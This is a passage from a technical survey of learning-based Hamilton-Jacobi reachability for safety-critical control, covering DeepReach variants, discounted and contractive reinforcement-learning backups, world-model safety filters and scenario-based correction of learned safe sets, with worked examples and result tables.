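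The three-way effect is real, but these two runs don't show that the learned tube has the right shape. All three vehicles followed the same learned value function, so the collision shows only that these evaders failed, and better ones might have escaped. A comparison run with the pairwise value functions ended without a collision, which Bansal and Tomlin take as a sign that the danger comes from the three-way interaction. The same outcomes would also be possible if the starting state was safe and the nine-variable controller controlled the vehicles badly.

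The ten-variable problem is a reach-avoid problem in which a car must use the oncoming lane to pass a stranded vehicle while another car approaches. The variables are the position, heading, speed and steering angle of each moving car. Both cars must reach their goals without hitting anything or leaving the road. Without a safety filter, their planned paths led to a collision. With the learned value function as the filter, the first car passed closer to the stranded vehicle, the second swerved towards the kerb, and both reached their goals. In another scenario, the first car ignored the filter and the second planned to drive nearer the centre line. The same network, without retraining, made the second car swerve harder. The paper illustrates these scenarios but gives no failure rate over many starting states.

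### Does the cost still grow with dimension?

The error hardly changed when the two-vehicle game went from three variables to six, and training took only an hour longer. But the six-variable value function depends only on the three relative coordinates. The experiment shows that a network can find such a redundancy without help, which an ordinary grid cannot. It gives little evidence that a network can escape the curse of dimensionality when the value function varies in six independent directions.

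Bansal and Tomlin attribute the similar results to the underlying function being equally complex in both cases, and they do not expect DeepReach to overcome the curse of dimensionality in general. They suggest that the value functions of many common robots have some low-dimensional structure, which would account for the results with nine and ten variables.

Training for 100,000 iterations with 65,000 states each produces 6.5 billion samples, only about as many points as a nine-dimensional grid with 12 points per axis. The network has to interpolate between these samples, and the loss does not measure whether it does so correctly.

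### Building in the terminal values

In the original loss, the terminal error and the residual compete, and a poor choice of λ lets one dominate. An error at the final time then spreads backwards to all earlier times. Singh, Feng and Bansal (2024), in *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes*, remove the competition by writing the value function as

V_θ(x, t) = l(x) + (T − t)·O_θ(x, t),

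where O_θ is the output of the network. At t = T the second term vanishes, so V equals l whatever the weights are. The loss then needs only the residual, and λ disappears. Differentiating the formula gives ∂V/∂t = −O_θ at the final time, so a network with random initial weights starts with random rates of change there. A short pretraining phase pushes these outputs to zero first.

For the moving point, the correct O is −1 to the left of the target, 0 to the right of its middle, and a ramp in between. As t approaches T, the ramp steepens into a jump at the kink in l. The formula therefore sets the terminal values, but the network still has to fit the steep ramp near the kink.

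Singh and colleagues measured how much of the state space each method could certify at a 99.99% safety level, after a sampling-based correction of the learned values. The table gives averages over five random initializations. The "difference only" method uses V = l + O_θ, without the factor T − t.

| System | State variables | DeepReach | Difference only | Exact terminal values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
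| Rimless wheel | 2 | 44.1% | 41.1% | 51.4% |
| Bicycle robot among five obstacles | 5 | 41.4% | 35.4% | 61.1% |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 0.4% | 11.7% | 33.4% |
| Three aircraft | 9 | 62.3% | 55.1% | 68.6% |

Learning the difference between the value function and l performed worse than DeepReach on three of the four systems, so the improvement comes from fixing the terminal values exactly. The improvement was largest for the rocket, whose landing zone is so small that a slight error in the terminal values changes the result completely.

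Only the first two systems had grid solutions for comparison. The rimless wheel, a simple model of walking, is a hub with spokes that rolls down a slope and changes speed abruptly whenever a new spoke hits the ground. DeepReach missed part of the tube near these impacts and recovered 88.8% of the true volume, compared with 98.1% for the exact version.

For the bicycle robot, the two methods recovered similar shares of the grid solution's volume before correction, 92.4% and 95.1%, but afterwards DeepReach could certify only two-thirds as much of the state space as the other method. The correction has to allow for the worst errors, which Singh and colleagues suspect lay in the narrow gaps between obstacles. The grid was coarse, with only 12 points each for speed and heading, because a finer one exceeded the computer's memory.

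Later methods adopted the idea. In *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation*, the weight on l decays exponentially as the time left increases, so the kinks in the target function have less influence far from T.

### Supervision from linear games and simulations

The residual provides a weak training signal when random samples cover the state space thinly. Sharpless, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Supervision for Nonlinear, High-Dimensional Neural Control and Differential Games*, therefore give the network an approximate solution to refine. They replace the nonlinear dynamics with linear ones, compute values at individual states with the Hopf formula, and train the network on these values in combination with the residual.

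The residual then has to correct both the linear model's errors and the errors from solving for each final time separately. Sharpless and colleagues tested two training schemes on a 50-variable game and a 10-variable quadrotor, and report gains in either speed or accuracy on both problems.

In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) use simulation to generate labels for the nonlinear system itself. Model predictive control (MPC) looks for a good sequence of inputs by simulating their effects. The sampling-based version they use tries many sequences from a given state, and the lowest l along the best trajectory becomes a label for V. The training loss adds the error on these labels to the residual, and a final training stage reduces the number of unsafe states that the network classifies as safe.

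When the system has no disturbance and the target is a failure set, such a label is conservative, meaning it is never above the true value, because no sampled sequence can do better than the optimal control. If the braking car is 25 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s, the true value is 5. If the best sequence found amounts to braking at 9 m/s² instead of 10, the label is about 2.8.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, compared the method with plain DeepReach. They simulated a million random starts for each network under its induced policy, the controller derived from the network's gradient. On a vertical drone, plain DeepReach classified nearly the entire state space as safe, but 81% of the states in its safe set led to failure. With MPC labels, this share was 1.4%. On a 13-variable quadrotor, the labels reduced it from 3.7% to 0.14%. These figures measure whether a value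 function and its own controller agree, so a start counts as a failure even if a better controller would have saved it.

An adversary makes labels harder to obtain because the outcome of a simulated trajectory now depends on how well both players act. A suboptimal control makes the label too low and a suboptimal disturbance makes it too high, so the label no longer bounds V in either direction. In 2025, Ryan Teoh, Sander Tonkens and colleagues introduced MADR (MPC-guided adversarial DeepReach), which extends the approach to this case.

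### Training without the gradient

All these methods still compute the residual, and so need an accurate gradient everywhere, including near kinks and over long horizons. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, return to the dynamic programming step from which the equation comes. With time in steps k and F(x, u, d) for the next state, the value function satisfies

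V(x, k) = min{ l(x), max_u min_d V(F(x, u, d), k + 1) }.

This contains no derivative, but it does contain a maximum and a minimum over the inputs, which a program can't find by trying every possible input. Feng and colleagues restrict the method to systems in which each input has fixed limits and enters the dynamics linearly. In continuous time, the best value of each input is then one of its limits, so the program compares V at the next state for the upper and lower limits and picks the better one.

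For the braking car at 20 m/s and a time step of 0.1 seconds, the gap shrinks by 2 metres whether the car brakes or coasts. Full braking leaves a speed of 19 m/s and a value of r − 20.05, while coasting leaves 20 m/s and r − 22. The program picks braking because its value is higher, and it makes this comparison without computing a slope.

A second network learns to imitate these choices, giving fast policies for both players. The value network then trains on an even mixture of one-step targets from the comparisons and longer simulations under the imitated policies. To keep errors from accumulating, Feng and colleagues divide the horizon into windows with a separate network for each. They train the last window's network first, correct it with further simulations, freeze it, and use it as the terminal condition for the window before.

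| Test | Measure | MPC-guided DeepReach | Gradient-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow passage, 8 seconds | Successful runs from starts known to be safe | 2.5% | 99.7% |
| 13-variable quadrotor and gate | Successful runs from random starts | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| 40-variable network | Failing states classed as successful | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| 80-variable network | Failing states classed as successful | 2.1% | 2.1% |

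The first two rows come from simulations and the last two from a comparison with the exact solution. The narrow passage requires one car to give way early in a long horizon, which almost never happened with MPC-guided DeepReach. The quadrotor has to fly through an opening in a wall within strict speed limits, and gravity makes success impossible from most random starts, so a low success rate is unavoidable. Even a carefully tuned controller that plans by simulation succeeded from only 2.1% of starts. In these two problems, the gradient-free method was also the only one for which a statistical test could certify any part of the learned safe set. Feng and colleagues found ripples in the sine network's value function for the quadrotor, as one would expect near sharp boundaries.

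The two methods are nearly equal in the last two rows, which have the highest dimension. The system in those rows has one uncontrolled "publisher" and many "subscribers", each with its own control, and it splits into small parts that can be solved exactly. The gradient-free method's advantage is therefore clearest on problems with long horizons and sharp constraints, rather than problems with many variables. It also trained in one hour instead of four or five, but Feng and colleagues attribute most of the speedup to faster software.

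They then trained a safety filter for a racing car from 128 × 128-pixel images. In 50 simulated trials of 40 seconds, the filtered car had no collisions on training or new tracks, while the same controller without the filter crashed in about half. The filtered car's true collision rate could still be as high as about 6% per trial. A physical model car then completed ten laps on an unfamiliar track without a collision. The input has more than 16,000 numbers, but they only describe the track around a car with a handful of state variables, so this problem too is highly structured.

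In discrete time, the best input can lie between its limits, for instance when a full step in either direction would overshoot. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not converge to the exact discrete-time solution because it restricts inputs to their limits.

### Games without a formula for the Hamiltonian

In Air3D, the best turn rates follow directly from the signs of two expressions, so the Hamiltonian has an explicit formula. If a vehicle loses speed as it turns, or wind drag depends on the square of the relative speed, there may be no such formula. The program must then find the best inputs by numerical optimization for every sample in every iteration. Training also requires the derivative of the result with respect to the network's weights, and computing it by differentiating through every optimizer step takes a lot of memory and time.

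*Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* proves that this tracing is unnecessary. Write p for the gradient ∇V_θ, and u* and d* for the optimal inputs. Then

∂H/∂θ = f(x, u*, d*)·∂p/∂θ,

which is what one gets by treating u* and d* as constants. A one-line example shows why. If H(p) is the maximum over u of p·u − u²/2, the best input is u* = p and H is p²/2, whose derivative is p. Holding u* fixed and differentiating p·u* − u*²/2 gives u*, which is also p. The best input does shift when p changes, but near a maximum a small shift makes no first-order difference.

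The theorem requires convex input sets, dynamics that vary smoothly with the inputs, and a unique pair of optimal inputs. The order in which the two players choose must also make no difference. The theorem covers inputs at their limits, where the standard alternative of differentiating the optimality conditions can become unstable.

Two experiments had grid solutions for comparison. In a two-variable pursuit game in which both players spend energy to move, the volume of the learned tube differed from that of the grid solution by 0.11%. In a six-variable version of the two-vehicle game, the evader slows down when it turns. The learned tube closely matched a grid solution computed in three relative coordinates and was slightly conservative. The slowing evader could escape from some states in which an evader with constant speed would be caught.

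Larger versions of the energy game combine 5 or 25 independent pairs of players, with failure as soon as any evader is caught or runs out of energy. Here the paper relies on 2,048 simulations of each:

| Simulation result | 10 variables | 50 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted safe but failed | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Predicted unsafe but escaped | 5.3% | 14.6% |

The pairs share no inputs, so the value of the whole game is the smallest of the pairs' values, and the 50-variable network could have been checked against exact solutions on 25 small grids. This separability also limits what the example can show about how the method handles high dimensions. The six-variable vehicle game, the publisher and its subscribers, and these independent pairs all have exact references because they reduce to small problems. For problems that do not reduce, the evidence that the networks are accurate comes from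 simulations.

For a six-variable quadrotor that must reach a goal in adversarial wind, the network predicted success from 922 of 2,048 starting states. In simulation, 837 of these reached the goal, 71 crashed and 14 ran out of time. Discarding states with values within 0.05 of zero removed most of these errors, but 27 of the remaining 825 still crashed.

### Errors at the boundary

Most of the figures so far are averages over the state space. In 40 dimensions, such an average can hide large errors in the shape of the tube, as Lee and colleagues found when they examined two-dimensional slices of the publisher and subscriber system. They compared the learned boundary with a nearly analytic reference on 100 slices and counted the slices where the learned boundary had the wrong number of curves.

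| Method, at its best learning rate | States classed as safe that failed | Slices with the wrong number of curves |
|---|---|---|
| DeepReach | 6.6% | 58% |
| MPC-guided DeepReach | 0.25% | 72% |
| Contract2Reach | 3.0% | 27% |

MPC-guided DeepReach had by far the fewest false safe states but the least accurate boundaries, and it produced no boundary on 9% of the slices. The slices occupy a negligible part of the 40-dimensional space, so random initial states are almost never near them. A safety filter acts at the boundary and uses the gradient there to choose the control, so these errors matter if the system ever visits those regions.

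Contract2Reach, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, solves the problem one time slice at a time, with separate weights for each. For slices Δ seconds apart and a simulated step of σ seconds, it looks for a function that satisfies

V(x, t) = min{ l(x), (1 − β)·V(x, t + Δ) + β·max_u V(x + σ·f(x, u), t) }, with β = Δ/(Δ + σ).

The later time slice is already known, but the unknown slice appears on both sides of the equation, so the program starts from a guess and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass, if computed exactly, multiplies the largest remaining error by at most β, so with Δ = σ this error at least halves. Lee and colleagues prove that the exact solution of this scheme approaches the true value function as both steps shrink to zero. The proof doesn't cover the neural networks' approximation error.

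Training needs the gradient of the value function V only to choose the control. It uses the lower of two estimates, one from the formula and one from a simulated trajectory, so a state counts as safe only if it is safe under both.

Lee and colleagues also varied the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move in each iteration. They measured the overlap between the predicted safe set and the set that the network's controller keeps safe, where 1 is a perfect match. On the 40-variable system, plain DeepReach reached 0.93 at its best learning rate but averaged 0.52 across all of them, with a standard deviation of 0.48. Contract2Reach averaged 0.92. For a system with no reference solution, an engineer would have to recognize a failed training run from simulations alone.

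## Learning the value function by reinforcement learning

Residual training requires a formula for the dynamics. An engineer who has only a simulator, or recordings of the system in operation, can use reinforcement learning instead. A reinforcement learning program tries inputs, observes the results and gradually improves its choices. It learns from *transitions*, each consisting of a state x, an input u and the next state x'.

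### Why adding up rewards does not measure safety

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the inputs with the highest total reward, usually giving later rewards less weight. Safety depends on the worst moment rather than the total, so *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) describes additive payoffs as unsuitable for reasoning about safety.

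Suppose a car's distance from an obstacle is 10, 10, −1, 10 and 10 metres at five moments on one route, and 2 metres throughout on another. If the reward is the distance, the totals are 39 and 10, so maximizing the total selects the route with the crash. The minimum distances are −1 and 2, so maximizing the minimum selects the safe route.

A penalty for crashes doesn't fully solve the problem if the program also earns rewards for progress. With a penalty of 100, a 1% chance of a crash reduces the average total reward by 1, so the program will take a shortcut with that risk if it adds more than 1 in progress rewards.

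### The discounted safety backup

For an infinite horizon without a disturbance, dynamic programming gives the recursion

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(x') }.

A *backup* replaces the value at x with the right-hand side of the recursion. Repeated backups may not converge to the true value function, because the recursion, like the infinite-horizon equation, also has constant solutions that are not the value function.

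Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, removed this ambiguity by discounting the future. The 2019 paper by Fisac and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning with the backup

V(x) = (1 − γ)·l(x) + γ·min{ l(x), max over u of V(x') },

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ it ends at x, and the score is l(x). Otherwise it continues, and the score is the lower of l(x) and the best next value. The backup is the average of these two outcomes.

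This backup is a *contraction*, meaning it brings any two candidate functions closer together by at least a fixed factor. If they differ by at most D at every state, their best next values also differ by at most D. Taking the minimum with l cannot increase the difference, multiplying by γ reduces it to at most γD, and adding (1 − γ)·l(x) to both leaves it unchanged. Repeated backups therefore converge to a single solution from any bounded starting guess.

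Without a formula for the dynamics, the program can't compute x' for every input, so it learns a function Q(x, u), the value of applying u at x and acting optimally afterwards. For each transition, it moves Q(x, u) a little towards the right-hand side of the backup, using the largest Q at x' as the best next value. V(x) is the largest Q(x, u) over all inputs u.

Fisac and colleagues compared the results of this procedure with analytic and numerical solutions. They also learned safe sets and controllers for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables, far too many to check the results against a grid solution.

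### What discounting costs

The discounted value can have the wrong sign. Suppose l is 1 at the current state, the best next value is −0.05, and γ is 0.9. The backup gives

0.1·1 + 0.9·(−0.05) = 0.055.

The state is doomed, since even the best input leads to a state with a negative value, but the program labels it safe.

For a failure target, this error can only make states appear safer than they are. The true V is never above l, so replacing part of it with l never gives a discounted value below V. The resulting tube can therefore omit unsafe states but never includes safe ones.

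The error grows with the time left before failure. Suppose a point moves right at a fixed speed of 1 towards the failure interval [0, 1], with l(x) = |x − ½| − ½ and time steps of one second. From −0.5, −1.5, −2.5 and so on, it always reaches the middle of the interval, so the true value is −½ at all these starts. The discounted value becomes positive at some distance from the target:

| γ | Nearest start that the discounted value labels safe | Backups that reduce an error to a tenth |
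|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −2.5 | 22 |
| 0.99 | −9.5 | 230 |
| 0.999 | −31.5 | 2,302 |

Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.999 pushes the mislabelled region about 13 times further from failure but requires about 100 times as many backups. Training therefore usually starts with a lower γ, so that early errors fade quickly, and then raises it towards 1. *λ-Reachability* notes that the solution recovers the undiscounted value as γ approaches 1. But training has to stop at some γ below 1, so doomed states far enough from failure can still have positive values.

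The choice of l also affects which starts are mislabelled. In this example, capping l at ½ leaves the failure set unchanged but lowers l at states far from it. With γ = 0.99, the cap moves the nearest mislabelled start from −9.5 to −68.5.

### Reaching a goal safely

Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, extended the discounted backup to reach-avoid problems. With l ≤ 0 in the goal, g > 0 in the forbidden set and a control that minimizes, it becomes

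V(x) = (1 − γ)·max{l(x), g(x)} + γ·max{ g(x), min{ l(x), min over u of V(x') } }.

Discounting again raises the value, but here a high value means that the system can't reach the goal safely. If l is 1, g is −1, the best next value is −0.05 and γ is 0.9, the result is again 0.055. The error is conservative, because the program rejects a state from which the system could succeed.

Hsu and colleagues prove that Q-learning with this backup converges under conditions analogous to those for ordinary Q-learning, and that the resulting set can be a conservative approximation of the true reach-avoid set, as close as desired. The proof does not cover a deep network's approximation errors, so they treat the network as an "untrusted oracle" and have a supervisor use a model to check its proposed plans before the system relies on them. They report that this retains a guarantee of zero violations. The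 guarantee therefore comes from the supervisor and its model rather than from the learned value.

Another way to discount a goal is to give a reward only at the first safe arrival. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns 0 to a failure and, in the deterministic case, βᵏ to an arrival after k steps without a violation, where the discount factor β is below 1. For a fixed policy, discounting does not change which states have a positive value. But with β = 0.9, an arrival after 100 steps has a value of only about 0.00003, which a neural network can easily fail to distinguish from 0.

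The reach-avoid backup doesn't account for what happens after the system reaches the goal. *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman formulations* introduces a "reach-always-avoid" problem, in which the system must keep avoiding failure afterward. *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) handles stabilization at the goal in a separate second step. Its contraction proof covers only the first step, which computes a discounted reach-avoid value. Its numerical results come from solving the differential equation, so they don't test how well a reinforcement learning program would learn this value.

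### Training against an adversary

Recorded transitions contain only the disturbances that occurred. If the next state is random, the backup averages over the possibilities. A 90% chance of a value of 1 and a 10% chance of −1 average to 0.8, which is positive despite the 10% chance of failure. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the recursion then computes the expected worst cost along a trajectory, not the worst possible one.

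For a worst-case guarantee, the backup has to take a maximum over the control and a minimum over the disturbance, as in the robust equation in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026). For continuous inputs, the program typically trains three networks. One estimates the value, another chooses the control to raise that estimate, and the third chooses the disturbance to lower it.

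All three networks are trained together, so each one's training targets change as the others are updated. The control and disturbance can then cycle. For x' = u·d with inputs of −1 or 1 and failure at x ≤ 0, the best disturbance against u = 1 is −1, the best control against that disturbance is −1, the best disturbance against that control is 1, and the cycle continues. Giving the disturbance network the current control input stops this cycle, because the network can then always output the opposite sign. This also matches the information pattern used to define the tube.

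A weak adversary makes the learned value too high. Suppose the road can reduce a car's braking from 10 to 8 m/s², but the disturbance network has learned to reduce it only to 9. A car travelling at 20 m/s then appears to need about 22 metres to stop, when it could need 25 metres, so a gap of 23 metres is wrongly classified as safe. More training data generated with the same adversary will not reveal the mistake.

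In the gradient-free study described earlier, Feng and colleagues also tested ISAACS, a reinforcement learning method that trains a controller and an adversary together. On the quadrotor gate problem, a statistical test could not certify any part of the safe set that ISAACS learned. They used the official ISAACS code and tuned it carefully, but the result comes from one difficult problem in a paper that proposes a competing method.

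### Learning from camera images

A robot with a camera may not have a list of positions and speeds to use as its state. It can instead use a *world model*, a network that compresses observations into a shorter list of numbers, called the *latent state*, and predicts how this state changes after each input.

In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) describe how to learn a safety filter in this latent space. They train the world model on data recorded under an ordinary task policy. A classifier learns which latent states represent failures, and its output serves as l. Q-learning with the discounted safety backup then produces a value function and a safe policy.

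The filter was tested on a simulated car that navigates from images and in a Safety Gymnasium driving task. It allowed fewer violations when it adjusted its switching threshold to its recent prediction errors than when the threshold was fixed, especially in conditions unlike the training data. This result supports the adaptive threshold but doesn't establish that the learned tube is accurate.

The world model adds another source of error because different physical states can have the same latent state. A single image may show a gap of 30 metres but not the car's speed. Braking at 10 m/s², the car can stop in that gap from 20 m/s but not from 30 m/s, which takes 45 metres. Huriot and colleagues use an encoder that combines each image with the previous latent state, which can help it infer speed. Even so, they acknowledge that the value of a latent state need not be the worst value among the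 physical states it could represent.

### Contraction without losing the tube

Three papers from 2026 take different approaches to finding a contractive backup that keeps the exact tube. None includes a disturbance in its dynamics.

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, multiply the target function by a positive discount that shrinks with time. In a failure problem, a trajectory's score becomes the smallest value of e^(−λs)·l(x(s)), where s is the time since the start and λ > 0 is the discount rate. Since e^(−λs) is positive, it can't change the sign of l. For a short time step σ, this leads to the backup

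V(x) = min{ l(x), γ·max over u of V(x') }, with γ = e^(−λσ).

In the earlier example with l = 1, a next value of −0.05 and γ = 0.9, it gives −0.045, so the state remains unsafe. For the point approaching [0, 1], the values at −2.5, −9.5 and −31.5 are about −0.36, −0.17 and −0.017. All three have the right sign, although a network error of 0.02 could still flip the sign of the last.

They prove that their exact operator, which follows the continuous trajectory throughout each step, is a contraction whose only fixed point is the discounted Hamilton-Jacobi value. They also show that the discrete-time version converges to this operator. But the discount removes the safety margin on an infinite horizon. If l is bounded and positive along a trajectory, e^(−λs)·l approaches 0, so every safe state has value 0. The unsafe states are then those with V < 0, not V ≤ 0.

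In *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026) return to additive rewards but choose them so that nothing can offset a failure. The running cost is 0 outside the target and negative inside, and the value is its discounted integral over time. If the target is an open set and the control steers towards it, this value is negative exactly when the control can bring the system into the target before the horizon ends, and 0 otherwise. They state that the version for avoiding a target is analogous.

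Suppose the running cost inside the target is l, the discount rate is 1 per second and the horizon is long enough for the point to cross the target. The value is then about −0.15 at the target's left edge and −0.008 at −3. Every safe state has value 0, even on a finite horizon, so this function doesn't measure how close a safe state is to danger.

If each step follows the dynamics exactly, the backup multiplies the difference between any two value functions by at most e^(−λσ), where λ is the discount rate, and preserves the tube for any step length σ. With approximate steps, such as x + σ·f(x, u), the backup is still a contraction, but Solanki and colleagues prove only that its fixed points converge to the correct solution as σ approaches 0. Shorter steps also weaken the contraction. At a discount rate of 1 per second, the factor is about 0.99 for steps of 0.01 seconds and 0.999 for 0.001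 seconds. Solanki and colleagues experiment on a system with two state variables, where they can compare the learned values with a numerical solution.

The third approach, Contract2Reach, uses no discount. Its contraction factor, Δ/(Δ + σ), depends only on the gap Δ between time slices and the simulated step σ. The convergence result of Lee and colleagues, described earlier, covers the value's magnitude as well as its sign. At fixed step sizes, the computed value is still an approximation and can misclassify states near the tube's boundary.

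| Backup | What it preserves | For which time steps |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted safety backup | True value and tube only as γ approaches 1 | Discrete steps |
| Reach-cost operator | Sign of the value | Any exact step; the discrete version converges to the exact operator |
| Running cost | Sign of the value | Any exact step; approximate steps as σ approaches 0 |
| Contract2Reach | Value and sign | As Δ and σ both approach 0 |

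A contraction also limits how much a network's errors can accumulate, but the limit can be very loose. Lee and colleagues cite a general bound for repeated approximate backups with contraction factor β. If each backup has an error of at most δ and each choice of control loses at most ε, the value of the resulting policy is eventually within

(ε + 2βδ)/(1 − β)²

of the optimum. For β = ½, this equals 4(ε + δ). For β = 0.99, it is about 10,000(ε + 2δ). Contract2Reach can achieve β = ½ by setting σ equal to Δ, but the bound then applies to each slice separately, and errors can still pass from one slice to the next.

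*Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026) uses certified bounds on the learning error to construct sets that bound the true tube from inside and outside.

### Compared with training on the residual

Residual training, as in DeepReach, needs the equations of motion and a way to evaluate the Hamiltonian. Reinforcement learning needs only transitions, so it can use a simulator whose equations are unavailable or too complicated to write down. The 2026 operators don't all have this advantage in practice. Contract2Reach, for example, uses known dynamics f to simulate steps from chosen states.

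When the inputs enter the dynamics in a simple way, the Hamiltonian gives the worst disturbance directly from the spatial gradient of V. The residual method then needs no separate adversary, although an inaccurate gradient still leads to the wrong disturbance. Reinforcement learning has to find that disturbance by training, which is harder but doesn't require the gradient. This is an advantage near kinks in V, where a smooth network represents the gradient poorly.

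Residual training and reinforcement learning both have trouble with long horizons. In residual training, errors near the final time T can spread to earlier times. Reinforcement learning can learn one value function for an infinite horizon, but the ordinary safety backup then has no terminal time at which the values are known. Feng and colleagues identify this lack of known terminal values, together with the moving targets of adversarial training, as a source of accumulating errors. Their method uses simulated transitions but sets the values at the final time to known ones, as residual training does.

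Their experiments show that neither approach is reliable on difficult problems. ISAACS failed the statistical test on the quadrotor. RARL, a reinforcement learning method for reach-avoid problems, failed it in the narrow passage, and MPC-guided DeepReach failed it in both problems.

Lee and colleagues compare Contract2Reach, their method with an undiscounted backup, with MPC-guided DeepReach, which uses residual training. The better method depends on the system. On the vertical drone, 0.06% of the states that Contract2Reach classed as safe led to failure under its own controller, compared with 1.4% for MPC-guided DeepReach. On the 13-variable quadrotor, MPC-guided DeepReach did slightly better, at 0.14% compared with 0.24%, which Lee and colleagues attribute to its final training stage. Their comparison does not include a method trained with the discounted safety backup.

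## Correcting a learned tube by sampling

Most large systems have no grid solution to compare with a learned value function, so engineers test the function by simulation. If it classifies a state as safe, its induced policy should keep the system out of the failure set from that state, and a rollout can check this. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (Lin and Bansal, 2022) uses the failed rollouts to decide how much to correct the learned values. The method works with any value function and policy, whether they come from DeepReach, reinforcement learning or a grid.

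### The correction level

Write Ṽ(x) for the learned value at the start of the horizon, and J(x) for the smallest l along the rollout from x under the induced policy. Without a disturbance, a single rollout gives J(x), apart from numerical error. For a failure target, the *correction level* δ is the highest learned value among the states whose rollouts fail:

δ = max{ Ṽ(x) : J(x) ≤ 0 }.

Every state x with Ṽ(x) > δ lies outside the true tube. Because δ is the maximum learned value among states whose rollouts fail, the rollout from x must succeed, so J(x) > 0. The best control does at least as well as the induced policy, so V(x) ≥ J(x) > 0.

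For the undisturbed braking car, suppose a network has learned r − v²/25 for speeds up to 20 m/s, when the true value is r − v²/20. The learned value still falls as speed rises, so the induced policy brakes fully, and its rollouts fail at gaps of up to v²/20. At that gap the learned value is v²/100, which is largest at 20 m/s, so δ = 4 for the whole state space. The corrected rule accepts only states with r − v²/25 > 4. At 20 m/s this requires a gap of more than 20 metres, which matches the true value. At 10 m/s it requires more than 8 metres, although any gap over 5 metres is safe, and it rejects a parked car 3 metres from the obstacle.

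The correction can also enlarge the safe set. If the network has learned r − v²/20 − 1, then δ is −1 and the corrected rule accepts states that the network rejected.

A failed rollout does not prove that a state is in the true tube, because a better controller might have avoided the failure. The correction level therefore covers errors in the policy as well as the values, but every certified state has a known controller that works from there. For a goal target the signs are reversed, so δ is the lowest learned value among the states that miss the goal, and the certified states are those with learned values below δ.

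### Estimating the level from random states

Finding δ exactly means maximizing over infinitely many states, and the functions involved can have many local maxima. Lin and Bansal use *scenario optimization*, which replaces a condition on infinitely many cases with the same condition on a finite random sample. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Start with the level at −∞.
2. Draw N random states, independently and uniformly, from those whose learned value is above the current level, and simulate each one.
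3. If any rollout fails, raise the level to the highest learned value among the failures and go back to step 2 with new states.
4. If no rollout fails, stop and return the current level.

In practice the algorithm stops after three or four rounds. For the braking car with gaps of up to 50 metres and 75,683 states per batch, the first batch would typically raise the level to about 3.9. Only about 0.0015% of the states above that level still fail, so the next batch would contain about one failing state.

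The sample size must satisfy

N ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/β) + 1).

If the algorithm stops, then with probability at least 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of the states above the returned level are in the true tube. Lin and Bansal choose ε = 10⁻³ and β = 10⁻¹⁶. Since ln(10¹⁶) is about 36.84, N must be at least 2,000 × 37.84, or 75,683.

Increasing accuracy requires many more samples than increasing confidence. Raising β from 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻³ would only reduce N to 15,816, whereas reducing ε to 10⁻⁴ would raise it to about 757,000. The formula does not depend on the number of state variables, which is the method's main attraction for large systems.

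A direct argument requires about half as many rollouts. If more than a fraction ε of a fixed set fails, the chance that N independent rollouts all succeed is less than (1 − ε)^N. For the same ε and β, 36,823 rollouts make this smaller than β. The general formula requires more because it also covers problems in which the same samples determine the solution.

### Results for cars and a rocket

The first test used a car that drives at 0.6 m/s, turns at up to 1.1 radians per second and must avoid a disc of radius 0.25 metres. Lin and Bansal deliberately undertrained the network, stopping after 8,000 epochs instead of 100,000. The algorithm took four iterations and returned δ = 0.3728, which is larger than the radius of the obstacle. In the slices they plotted, the corrected tube contained the whole tube computed on a grid with 101 points per axis. Three of a million new rollouts from the corrected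 safe set failed.

The network's errors were concentrated near one heading, but the correction enlarged the tube at every heading. To reduce the unnecessary enlargement, Lin and Bansal trained a second network to predict rollout results, sorted the states into ten groups by predicted result, and ran the algorithm separately in each group. The second network doesn't need to be accurate, because it only forms the groups and each group gets its own rollouts. The grouping increased the certified volume by 35%.

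With full training, δ was −0.0016, so the learned function was already slightly conservative. Lin and Bansal suggest using δ to compare networks when no true solution is available. The table shows their results for fully trained networks.

| Problem | State variables | Safe set lost to the correction | Failures in a million new rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car avoiding a disc | 3 | 0% | 32 |
| Car reaching a disc | 3 | 10% | not given |
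| Three cars avoiding each other | 9 | 26% | 5 |
| Rocket landing | 6 | not given | 5 |

The fully trained network for avoiding the disc had 32 failures, compared with 3 for the undertrained one, because its level left almost no margin. Both rates are far below the permitted 1,000 per million. Lin and Bansal take the 26% loss as a sign that learned values are less accurate in higher dimensions, although the problems also differ in other ways.

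### Tolerating some failures

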